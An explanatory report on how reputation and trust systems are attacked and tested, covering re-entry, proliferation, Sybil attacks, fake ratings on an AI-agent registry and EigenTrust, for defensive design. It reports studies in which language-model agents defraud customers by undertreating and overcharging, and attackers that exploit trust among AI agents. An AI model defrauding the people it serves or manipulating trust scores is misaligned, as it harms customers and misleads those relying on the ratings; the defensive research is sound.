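*Re-entry* means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. It is worthwhile whenever a newcomer's prospects, minus the expense and effort of opening a new account, are better than those of the old identity. Hoffman and colleagues note that systems that count only complaints are especially vulnerable, because a new seller looks as good as one with ten years of sales and no complaints.

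*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) includes this attack in a simulated used-car market where language models buy and sell. A seller's score is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes, and new sellers start at 0.8. The dishonest operator abandons an identity when its score falls below 0.3. Since new identities are free, it could probably do better by switching sooner. Starting everyone at a lower score would make switching less attractive, but it would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

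Attackers can also combine methods. In the *oscillation attack* that Hoffman and colleagues describe, a group splits into two teams. One team cheats while the other behaves well, building up its own scores and slowing the fall of the cheating team's. When the cheating team's scores get too low to be useful, the teams swap roles. A filter that looks for accounts that deal almost exclusively with each other may miss this attack, because members with different roles don't need direct contact.

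### Five trust systems that simple cheats defeated

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested several of these attacks on five published trust systems:

- Tran and Cohen's system, in which each buyer learns only from her own purchases.
- The Beta Reputation System, which pools buyers' reports and estimates a seller's honesty from the numbers of honest and dishonest sales.
- TRAVOS, which makes a similar estimate but consults other buyers only when a buyer has too little experience of her own, and discounts reports from people who have been unreliable.
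- Yu and Singh's system, which also starts from the buyer's own experience and treats having no evidence about a seller differently from having mixed evidence.
- Basic Trunits, an earlier design by Kerr and Cohen, in which a seller must put up "trust units" for each sale and loses them if it cheats.

Each simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the attack being tested. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, with a 25% margin, and buyers took 14 days to find out whether a seller had cheated them. Kerr and Cohen made the test easy for the systems. Buyers always reported honestly, and if a system used other buyers' reports, every buyer received reports from all the others.

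The lag attackers behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15, then abandoned their accounts and opened new ones. The re-entry attackers never made an honest sale. They advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply, which made it harder for buyers to find an honest seller. The value-imbalance attackers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. In an attack that Kerr and Cohen call *proliferation*, sellers delivered everything they sold but offered the same goods through many accounts. When a buyer picks at random among equally rated sellers, someone with nine accounts wins the sale over a rival with one account 90% of the time.

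The table shows the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. Where the figure is above 100, attackers earn more on average than honest sellers.

| System | Random cheating | Lag | Value imbalance | Re-entry | Proliferation | Several at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 139 | 146 | 5,573 | 332 | 6,765 |
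| Beta | 63 | 59 | 126 | 229 | 307 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 74 | 225 | 310 | 318 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 270 | 200 | 263 | 492 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 101 | 35 | 292 | 521 | 578 |

Random cheating was the usual test at the time, and four of the five systems passed it. None of them withstood re-entry or proliferation. Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because its rewards and penalties were proportional to the value of the sale, but it gave newcomers free trust units, so cheats kept rejoining to collect more.

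TRAVOS has better protection against lying buyers than the version of Beta in this test, but it did worse against every attack aimed at it. Its buyers were slower to accept other people's reports, and they stopped listening to warnings once they had enough experience of their own. A designer who adds protection against false complaints should check how much longer true ones take to have an effect.

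These percentages don't predict results in a real marketplace, because two-thirds of the sellers in the test were dishonest, new accounts were free, and no staff investigated complaints. But Kerr and Cohen also chose the attackers' settings arbitrarily and never tuned them, so a determined cheat might do better.

### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

In the last column of the table, the cheats didn't know which system they were facing. They opened several accounts and used a different attack in each. They left out proliferation because it would have swamped the rest. Accounts whose attacks failed made few sales and cost nothing to keep, while the successful ones attracted more business, so the cheats didn't have to work out the rule or choose between attacks.

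Keeping scores secret may not stop attackers, since Kerr and Cohen's cheats could tell from their own sales what was working without seeing any scores. *To trust or not to trust* (2025), which proposes a trust system for groups of AI agents, is more optimistic about secrecy. It considers an attacker who refines messages using feedback from the trust scores, but dismisses this as unrealistic because outsiders can't access the scores.

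Secrecy has some value. When Sirur and Muller let their attacker see which users still trusted him, he did modestly better, mainly at medium speeds. A very fast attacker gained little because he could try everyone. Hiding the rule or the scores should likewise slow an attacker who loses something with each failed attempt, but it does little against one who loses nothing. Charging for accounts or listings would probably do more. In a test, it is safest to assume that the attacker knows the rule.

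### When AI buyers ignore a seller's record

A reputation deters cheating only if buyers act on it. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied this in a market for *credence goods*, which are services such as car repairs where only the seller knows what the customer needs. All the participants were copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1.

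Each market had four experts and four buyers, who met for 16 rounds. A buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and earned $10 if an expert solved it or $1.60 for staying out of the market. Experts could use an expensive treatment, which cost them $6 and solved either problem, or a cheap one, which cost them $2 and solved only small problems. They could undertreat (use the cheap treatment on a big problem), overtreat (use the expensive treatment on a small problem), or overcharge (bill for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one).

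In half the markets, buyers could recognise each expert from earlier rounds, while in the others the experts' labels changed every round. Erlei and Meub compared the results with an earlier laboratory experiment that tested people under nearly the same rules.

| Experts | Undertreatment: anonymous | Undertreatment: recognisable | Overcharging: anonymous | Overcharging: recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
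| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| AI, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| AI, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| AI, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |

Being recognisable made people somewhat more honest on both measures. Among AI experts with no stated goal, undertreatment fell but overcharging rose. Erlei and Meub also recorded what experts intended to do to every buyer, including those who went elsewhere. By that measure, reputation reduced both kinds of fraud in this group, but only by a few percentage points. Instructions had a much larger effect, and experts told to care about fairness rarely undertreated anyone, whether or not buyers could recognise them.

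The effect on buyers' earnings was inconsistent too. When experts had no stated goal, the four buyers together earned $184 over the 16 rounds if they could recognise experts and $103 if they couldn't. When experts were selfish, the buyers earned $55 if they could recognise them and $160 if they couldn't. The buyers who earned $55 would have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

Buyers could often tell when an expert had undertreated them, because they paid and got nothing back. But they chose mainly by price and kept returning to cheap experts who had cheated them. Karten and colleagues found something similar in Agent Bazaar. Honest sellers had nearly perfect scores and fraudulent ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but AI buyers without special instructions didn't systematically use the difference.

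Erlei and Meub's result has limited relevance to public star ratings, because each buyer knew only about her own dealings. Everyone also knew when the game would end, which in theory can be enough to make reputation worthless among selfish players. Experts have no reason to be honest in round 16, the last round. Buyers therefore expect fraud in that round whatever happens in round 15, so experts have no reason to be honest in round 15 either, and so on back to the first round. Tests should include markets with no known end.

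### Attackers that learn

Many tests still use attackers that follow a script. *DGTEN* (2025), which presents a method for estimating trust in changing networks, uses four scripted attacks: false praise, false complaints, switching between good and bad conduct, and a slowly growing campaign of false praise. Scripted attacks are useful for finding known weaknesses, but they cover only what the designer has already thought of.

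Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, proposed testing a reputation system against an agent that looks for the strategy with the highest reward. The tester only has to supply two functions. One gives the agent's new reputation after any action, and the other gives the reward for an action at its current reputation. The agent can then compare taking a profit now with protecting its reputation for later. Finding the best strategy can take too much computation in a complicated market, and the result depends on the rewards the tester assumes.

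Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, can search for good strategies without checking them all. In *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT*, Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar (2025) used a simple form of it for one of their attackers. The attacker had five tactics for manipulating trust scores in a simulated network of 16 devices, and usually repeated whichever had worked best so far. Two of the three learning-based defences identified the malicious devices perfectly.

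All three defences failed against a simpler attack, in which devices behaved honestly until they had built up trust and then turned malicious together. The defences' F1 scores dropped to between 0.11 and 0.16, where 1 means perfect detection and both missed attackers and false alarms lower the score. A learning attacker that judges tactics by immediate reward may never discover this tactic, because honest behaviour earns nothing at first. Testers should therefore reward the attacker for its total profit over the whole run.

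*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) also tested an attacker that waits before misbehaving, in networks of AI agents that learn whom to trust during a warm-up period. The attacker gave correct answers during the warm-up and wrong ones afterwards. It succeeded far more often than it would have with no trust scores at all, because the scores were frozen after the warm-up and it kept the trust it had earned. Continuing to update the scores restored much of the protection.

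Other recent attackers adjust to the defence as they go. The fake raters in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) work in rounds and monitor the platform's reaction. They also track how suspicious they look, based on how often they give extreme ratings, whether they have praised the target, and how much their choices overlap. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that stops a group of AI agents from agreeing. The attacker trains against a learned model of the other agents, which takes less computation than running them all. It doesn't target a reputation score, but a tester could use the same method to train an attacker that does.

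Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that language models trained to sell to simulated customers also became better at selling to real ones.

### A test procedure

The tester should first write down the figures that determine the payoff from cheating: prices, profit margins, commission, delivery times, and the cost of a new account and a fake rating. For a carpool lane, these would be the toll and time saved, the fine, and the chance of getting caught. The results can depend heavily on these figures. Free accounts made re-entry under a new identity profitable in all five of Kerr and Cohen's systems, but a $50 account fee might make it unprofitable in a market for cheap goods.

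The next run has no manipulators but includes the usual mistakes, late deliveries and unfair complaints. It shows what honest participants would earn without manipulation. The tester then adds attackers and keeps everything else the same.

The first attackers can follow the scripts in this catalogue, with a range of settings for each. Later ones should be able to combine attacks, run several accounts and change tactics between rounds. Testers can also give a language model the full rules and ask it to plan an attack, which takes little effort and may turn up something they missed. Attackers that learn need enough rounds for their profits to stop rising, because ending the test early makes the system look safer than it is.

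The tester should record three results for each attack:

- **Manipulation cost:** what the attacker spends to get past the level at which others change their behaviour, including the cost of failed accounts and any honest sales made at a loss.
- **The manipulator's gain:** its profit after those costs, minus what it could have earned honestly.
- **Honest participants' loss:** how much less they earn, or how much longer they wait, than in the run without manipulators.

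Suppose 100 honest sellers would each earn $10,000 if nobody manipulated ratings, but earn only $9,400 when ten other sellers do. Each of those ten could also have earned $10,000 honestly, but instead spends $1,000 on fake ratings and brings in $14,000, for a gain of $3,000. Together the manipulators gain $30,000, while the honest sellers lose $60,000. If the manipulators had poor products and could have earned only $4,000 honestly, each would gain $9,000 by cheating. Comparing cheats with the average honest seller, as Kerr and Cohen did, can therefore understate how tempting cheating is for sellers with bad products.

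After any change to the rules, the tester should run every attack again, not just the one the change was meant to stop. To keep track of this, Prost describes each gaming action by its effect on every signal. Simulations of his design led to eight corrections before anyone had built the system.

Even a long test can't prove that a system is safe because, as Kerr and Cohen point out, a failed attack shows only that this attacker didn't find a weakness. A report of "no profitable attack found" should therefore state how many accounts the attackers could open, what they knew about the rules and how many rounds they had in which to learn.

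## Limiting the power of fake identities

Re-entry and proliferation beat all five trust systems that Kerr and Cohen tested, largely because new accounts were free. Proliferation is a kind of *Sybil attack*, in which one party runs many identities that appear to be independent participants. A seller can use these identities to rate herself, outvote honest buyers or fill a page of search results.

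### Why free identities can't be unique

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a computer, from the identities it presents. Someone dealing with strangers over a network sees only the identities. To find out whether two identities belong to different entities, she can ask an authority she trusts, test them herself, or rely on identities she has already accepted.

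A test has to demand something that one entity can't do twice at the same time. Suppose each newcomer must solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary laptop busy for a minute. An attacker with 50 times the computing power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass for 50 newcomers. A harder puzzle would lock out ordinary laptops without changing the attacker's advantage. And unless everyone takes the test at the same time, even an attacker with an ordinary laptop can pass under one name after another.

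Vouching has similar problems. Suppose a system admits anyone with ten vouchers. An attacker who gets ten identities in can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one laptop can get many identities admitted if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can split them into 100 groups of ten and show each group a different identity. Each identity collects ten vouchers, so all 100 are admitted.

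These methods would work only if all participants had nearly equal resources and tested one another simultaneously, and if each newcomer needed more participants to vouch for it than there were bad participants. Douceur considered this unrealistic for a large system. A designer who wants each participant to have exactly one identity therefore needs an authority. Some systems rely on one implicitly. For example, a site that allows one account per internet address depends on the organisations that hand out addresses, and a change in their policy can undermine the one-account limit.

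Without an authority, a designer can still make extra identities expensive, but honest newcomers then have to pay for their first one.

### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap identities

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes an online support group for parents of premature babies. A girl deceived its 400 or so members for months. Afterwards the group began checking that members really were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

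Their model explains why this suspicion is hard to avoid. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see what each identity has done, but not who is behind it.

If identities are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the last round. This makes cheating unprofitable, so everyone cooperates. If players can freely create new identities, a cheater can escape punishment by returning in the next round as a newcomer. Players could deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone after a single case of it, but then one person pressing the wrong key would end cooperation for everybody.

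In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who cheat them some of the time. A cheat who starts again under a new identity then loses as much as she could gain by cheating, but honest newcomers are cheated too. If a fraction α of the players leave each round, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under permanent identities. The average is 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.86 if a quarter leave.

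Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement can do noticeably better. The size of the loss is specific to their game, but newcomers to real markets face dues too. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. When strangers traded cards online for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send her cards first.

### Rating AI agents on a public registry

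Software makes identities even easier to create. On 29 January 2026, the ERC-8004 standard went live on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public database that no single company controls). The standard lets AI agents list themselves and lets others rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied its use on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

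The standard has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a transferable token that links to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings, each with a number, optional tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to evidence. The Validation Registry is for independent checks, such as re-running an agent's work, but it was not deployed on the main networks during the study.

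Any account can rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. The rater doesn't have to register, put down a deposit or have used the agent. An earlier draft, published by Ethereum, required the agent to authorise each rater first. According to that draft, Sybil attacks would still be possible, since an agent can authorise its own extra accounts.

The October 2026 version of the study covers every registration and rating from launch to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, transaction fees and related payments. The data includes 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared at least one service. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* separately examined Ethereum data up to 9 June and found that about 95% of agents had no raters.

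To find coordinated raters, Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first funded each rater, since a new blockchain account usually needs funds for transaction fees. They then traced these funders back and grouped raters whose money came from the same source. They also linked two raters if the same account had funded one on Ethereum and the other on Base.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
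| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Agents with no valid rating after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Some groups of raters behaved much like automated campaigns. On Ethereum, nine linked raters wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of these were scores of 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions.

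Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised an agent's score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BSC and hardly changed it on Base. On Base, flagged raters had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that had no link to a registration file. Few customers would have been choosing among those agents, so much of this activity may have had some purpose other than winning them business. The study didn't measure whether anyone lost money because of the flagged ratings.

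### The price of changing a score

If ratings run from 0 to 100, the number of top ratings needed to lift an agent's average to a target is

n × (target − current average) / (100 − target), rounded up,

where n is the number of ratings it already has. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two more to reach 90. Most agents had so few ratings that the median one below 90 needed only one, so the median manipulation cost was simply the fee for one rating. On Base that was about a quarter of a cent.

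The registry accepts ratings up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, rather than limiting them to 100, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Anyone using the scores should at least limit ratings to a fixed range before averaging them.

The median agent on Base, among those whose payments the researchers could trace, had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a false rating. An agent's revenue isn't what a manipulator would gain, but a false rating costs so little that even a very small gain would make it worthwhile.

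### Could the funding rule mislabel honest raters?

Two strangers may share a funder because they use the same cryptocurrency exchange, which can pay thousands of customers from one account. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges. Tracing the money back through several accounts makes such coincidences more likely.

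Platforms can create the same problem. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If a platform like this also paid its users' first transaction fees, the rule would treat all its users as one party.

The payment records are another reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and the rule flagged 713 of them (92.6%), the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof does not indicate whether a rating is genuine, because nobody checks it. But 668 of the proofs point to real payments into a single escrow service, which holds a customer's money until the job is done, so at least 611 of the flagged ratings refer to real payments. Some of these may come from honest customers, and others from manipulators who hired their own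 agents or copied details of somebody else's payment.

Raters can also be coordinated without being dishonest. A company might use one account to fund 20 programs that check whether agents respond. Their reports could be accurate, but it would still be wrong to count them as 20 independent opinions.

The study doesn't report how often the funding rule flags unrelated people, so the percentages are uncertain. The evidence is strongest on BSC, where one funder's 20 raters wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total. Even if every other flagged rater there were honest, most of the ratings would still come from one group. The Base figures depend more on the rule, because the group the study describes in detail there wrote only 800 of almost 123,000 ratings.

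The rule also misses manipulators who fund each account from a different source or use a smart contract. The researchers found the 80 accounts on Base by a separate check that traced the contract's payments to its operator.

An auditor could test the rule on accounts known to belong to different people and count the false links. The auditor could also leave out every funder that has paid thousands of accounts and see how far the percentages fall. Until someone has done this, limiting the combined weight of each funding group would be safer than deleting its ratings, because a limit does less harm to honest raters caught by mistake. Xiong and colleagues recommend such a limit and would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every account in the owner's funding group.

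### One dishonest dealer with many names

The registry data measure how common linked raters are, but not how buyers respond to linked sellers. Agent Bazaar, the simulated used-car market built by Karten and colleagues, tests this with 12 AI sellers and 12 AI buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest dealer runs 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 seller identities, depending on the simulation. It sells only poor cars but advertises them as better ones, using five writing styles so that the listings don't look alike. It also replaces any identity whose score falls below 0.3.

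Buyers saw up to five listings per round, with prices, descriptions and sellers' scores, and could buy one car or none. They avoided most of the fraud. With three fraudulent identities, the dealer took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which language model played the buyers.

Bids fell from about ten per round with three fraudulent identities to six with nine, as buyers skipped more listings. Wary buyers can skip honest cars too, so honest sellers may have lost some sales. The experiment can't show how many, because each fraudulent identity replaced an honest seller. With nine fraudulent identities, only three honest sellers remained, so buyers also had fewer honest cars to choose from. Sales per honest seller may even have risen. A better test would keep the number of honest sellers fixed and add fraudulent ones. Each setting also had only three runs.

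The researchers then warned the buyers that some sellers misrepresent their cars, gave them the usual price range for each level of quality, and told them to weigh the seller's score and their own past purchases. When there were six fraudulent identities, this guidance cut the dealer's share of revenue by about 30% and had little effect on trade. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

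Training a buyer helped less. Karten and colleagues trained a small language model by trial and error as one buyer alongside 11 untrained ones. During training, they gradually raised the number of fraudulent identities from three to about seven. The model's detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, but it still bought fraudulent cars 11% of the time. It bought from honest sellers between 17% and 33% of the time throughout, which the researchers describe as cautious. If many buyers behaved this way, honest sellers could lose a lot of trade.

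### Comparing the remedies

Better buyers reduce what each fake identity earns, while the other remedies make each identity more expensive. The seller in the earlier example can cheat 14 buyers before the first complaint appears, so she earns $1,050 more than she would by being honest. The first three remedies in this table are just large enough to cancel that gain.

| Remedy | Cost to a cheat | Cost to an honest newcomer |
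|---|---|---|
| Entry fee of $1,050 | $1,050 at every restart | $1,050 once |
| Deposit of $1,050 | $1,050 at every restart, if someone proves the fraud | About $53 a year in lost interest at 5% |
| Low starting score: 42 sales at cost price, with payment after delivery | $1,050 in lost profit at every restart | $1,050 in lost profit once |
| Phone verification | About $0.26 per account in the US, or less | $0.26 or less |
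| Proof of a real sale behind each rating | $10 per fake rating, for a $100 sale with 10% commission | No fee, but ratings build up more slowly |
| Identity check or proof of personhood | The price of using someone else's identity | Time, privacy and, for some people, access |

**Entry fees** are hard to set because the same amount matters more to some people than to others. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average and earn about 10 from honest play, so a poor player will pay at most 10 to join. Rich players care only a hundredth as much about money, so a fee has to exceed 100 to outweigh the 1 they gain by cheating once. Any fee high enough to stop rich players from cheating will shut out all the poor players.

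**Deposits** cost honest participants less than a nonrefundable fee because they get the money back. But someone has to decide when a participant has cheated, and newcomers need the money up front. The deposit also has to grow as the participant's business grows. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models AI agents that can steal the money customers entrust to them and then return under a new name. A better reputation gives an agent more to lose, but it also brings in more money to steal.

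Suppose an agent handles $1,000 in each period, earns a 10% fee and could steal the whole amount. Returning under a new name costs $50, and holding a deposit costs 2% of its value per period. In a simple version of the model that covers only the current period, a deposit of about $867 is needed to make stealing unprofitable. This costs an honest agent $17 of its $100 fee. If the agent handled only $100, a deposit of about $41 would be enough, because the $50 cost of returning would already be a strong deterrent. In both cases, the deposit could be smaller if the agent valued its future business.

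**A low starting score** deters re-entry only if buyers trust newcomers with very little. A lower price isn't enough, since someone who never delivers loses little by charging $90 instead of $100. In the table, newcomers get paid only after delivery, so they have to complete 42 honest sales without profit before they can steal anything. An honest newcomer bears the same loss but needs less cash up front than with a fee, and her customers get the benefit. Giving newcomers something for free encourages re-entry. One example is the starting credits in karma schemes, where people earn priority by giving way to others.

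**Phone verification** often costs an attacker less per account than the designer expects, because several accounts can share a number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculated this in *Identity Amortization* from prices published for fake Google accounts in 2013–14. A verification code cost 14 cents and worked for one account. A SIM card cost 42 cents at the high end of its price range and worked for at least five. Including other small costs, 60 accounts cost $8.74 with codes and $5.38 with SIM cards.

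Making codes a cent more expensive would raise the cost for honest newcomers who buy one, but not for attackers with SIM cards. Limiting each number to three accounts would bring the attacker's cost back up to $8.74 at no extra charge to people with one account, though it could inconvenience families that share a phone.

Limits like this work only while they stay strict. In 2023 Tor, a network that helps people browse anonymously, raised the number of servers allowed per internet address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues estimate that this made it 8% to 72% cheaper to control a quarter of the servers that do one particular job, depending on how much an address costs compared with running a server.

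The same researchers cite recent average prices for phone verification of 26 cents in the US and 10 cents in the UK. Those prices may discourage someone who needs thousands of rater accounts, but they won't stop a seller who can steal $1,050 with a single account.

Requiring **proof of a real sale** from raters is better than charging them an entry fee, because a customer who has already bought something can prove it at no extra cost. At the median price on Base, the 80 linked accounts paid about $2 for their 800 ratings. A fee of $1 per account would have added $80, but few honest customers would pay $1 to leave a review.

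The proof behind a rating has to involve a cost that a manipulator can't recover. A seller who buys from herself on a marketplace loses the commission, but an agent that pays itself on a blockchain may lose only a tiny transaction fee. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) proves a related limit for contests that pay people when later entrants credit their work. If a contest can't distinguish a stranger's credit from credit given by one's own second account, a rule that neither rewards fake credit nor punishes honest credit can't pay more for credit than it costs to fake. By the same reasoning, a rating that costs $10 to fake shouldn't be worth more than $10 to the seller. A site can also give more weight to raters connected to people it already trusts. Prost cites a proof that some rules of this kind can resist attacks by fake identities (Sybil attacks), while rules that treat every identity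 alike can't.

**Identity checks** come closest to giving each person one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the most common solution in the literature. In practice, someone has to check each person manually or face to face, and the authority must cancel lost and stolen identities. Many people, such as members of a support group for people with AIDS, have good reasons not to give their names.

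Friedman and Resnick propose a way to keep names private, which they explain with an envelope and carbon paper. A user writes down a pseudonym and seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper. The authority checks who she is and that she hasn't applied before, then signs the outside. The signature comes through on the paper inside, so she can prove that the authority approved her pseudonym without having seen it. Encryption can do the same electronically. She gets only one such pseudonym for each community, so she can't replace it if she cheats. Others can still use ordinary pseudonyms, but people have reason to distrust anyone who does.

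**Proof of personhood** shows that each account belongs to a different person, without necessarily revealing who. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each leaves with one online identity. Such a check would make it much harder for one person to run 80 rater accounts, but she could still pay 80 people to write the ratings. It would have done little against the fake reviews on Amazon, because sellers recruited real people who bought the products.

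## Combining ratings and rewarding honest raters

A site that can't keep out every fake rater can still limit the damage they do. It can choose a formula that gives false ratings less influence, and it can pay raters in a way that makes honesty worthwhile.

### How far five false ratings move a score

Suppose a seller has 20 honest ratings on a scale from 0 to 100: five of 55, ten of 60 and five of 65. She then buys five ratings of 100, which raises her plain average from 60 to 68.

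The *beta reputation formula* adds one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one:

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A rating of 60 counts as 0.6 good and 0.4 bad, so the seller's score rises from 59 to 67, almost as much as the average does. The formula makes more difference for new sellers. One false top rating gives a new seller a perfect average but a beta score of only 67, and she needs eight to reach 90. But a rating cost a quarter of a cent on Base, so eight would cost about two cents.

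The *median*, the middle rating when all are sorted, stays at 60. The seller would need ten false ratings to move it at all. But with 21, the false ratings outnumber the honest ones and the median jumps to 100, while the average would be only 80.

The median also works badly when honest raters disagree. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) cites research that found most Amazon ratings of books and CDs were either very good or very bad. Suppose 12 buyers give a seller 100 and eight give her 0. Her median is 100, but a rival can lower it to 0 with five false ratings of 0.

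| Score | Honest raters agree | After five false 100s | Honest raters disagree | After five false 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60 | 68 | 60 | 48 |
| Beta formula | 59 | 67 | 59 | 48 |
| Median | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Weighted by rater's standing | 60 | 61 | 60 | 59 |

The last row has the best overall result in the table, but it assumes that each false rater has a tenth of an honest rater's weight. Manipulators who use old, respectable accounts would have full weight, and honest newcomers would have very little. If the site bases each rater's standing on other users' ratings, manipulators can also raise their standing by rating each other.

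### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed a way to calculate everyone's standing at once. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some members answered almost any request with a fake or damaged file. It works as follows:

1. Each member subtracts the bad files it got from another member from the good ones. If Ann got eight good files and two bad ones from Bob, her trust in him is 6. Suppose her trust in Carol is 2 and her trust in Dan is −3.
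2. Each member changes negative numbers to zero and divides the rest by their total. Ann gives 75% of her trust to Bob, 25% to Carol and none to Dan. Everyone has the same amount to give, so a manipulator can't award its friends a million points. A drawback is that Dan, who cheated Ann, gets the same zero as a stranger.
3. Ann weights other people's opinions by her trust in them. If Bob gives half his trust to Eve and Carol gives Eve all of hers, Ann's trust in Eve is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 62.5%.
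4. She repeats this with the people they trust, and so on. The results eventually become the same for every member, and these are the global scores. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

In effect, all members pass on the trust they hold in every round. A ring of manipulators can exploit this by accepting outsiders' trust and passing it only to each other. If honest members send 5% of their trust to such a ring each round, their share of all trust shrinks by 5% per round, so the ring holds more than half after 14 rounds and eventually holds all of it.

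EigenTrust prevents this by restarting part of the trust in each round at a few members known to be honest:

t(next) = (1 − a) × Cᵀt + a × p

Here t is the list of scores, Cᵀt is what the members receive from each other, a is the share that restarts, and p divides that share among the trusted members. With a restart of 15%, the ring's share r settles where

r = 0.85 × [r + 0.05 × (1 − r)]

which gives r = 0.0425 / 0.1925, or about 22%. A restart of 50% would cut this to about 5%, but the scores would then depend much more on what a few trusted members think.

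The ring's total depends on how much trust honest members send it, so adding identities raises the total only if they attract more of that trust.

### Who pays for choosing the trusted members?

The operator has to find and check the trusted members, and mistakes do serious harm. If one of three trusted members belongs to the ring, the ring's share in the example rises from 22% to 48%. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, but leave open how best to choose them.

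An honest member who does good work in a part of the network that the trusted members rarely deal with will also get a lower score than she deserves. In *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, Marcianò also criticises EigenTrust for flattening everyone's scores, including those of honest participants. His alternative looks for pairs who rate each other highly but get little trust from anyone else. Without the second condition, the method could mistake the best honest members for a ring, since they also tend to rate each other highly.

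PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, avoids the choice by dividing the restart equally among all members, so fake identities get a share of it. In the example, a ring with half of all identities would hold 61% of the trust. Nookplot, the AI-agent platform, uses PageRank with a 15% restart to score agents by who vouches for them. It adds an "influence floor" to limit spam from accounts with low scores.

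In simulations of EigenTrust with 63 honest members, bad files fell to around 10% of downloads, even when manipulators made up to 70% of the network. Many of the remaining bad files were honest mistakes. But these manipulators acted separately, and the test assumed nobody interfered with the calculation. In a real network without a central operator, members would calculate each other's scores and settle differences by majority vote, which a group with over 40% of the members could influence.

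EigenTrust has more trouble when malicious members work together. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that it performs poorly against an attack by two kinds of malicious members. Kamvar and colleagues describe an attack of this type, in which one team shares only good files and uses the trust it earns to promote a second team that shares only bad ones. The first team deserves all the ratings it gets from honest members, so the scores become inaccurate only when it passes that trust on.

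When everyone in the simulation downloaded from the highest-scoring member available, one member did most of the work and newcomers had no chance to prove themselves. Kamvar and colleagues instead chose members with probability proportional to their scores, and reserved a 10% chance for choosing a member with a score of zero. This lets honest newcomers build a reputation, but it gives the same chance to manipulators who return under new names.

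### Why some formulas can't resist fake identities

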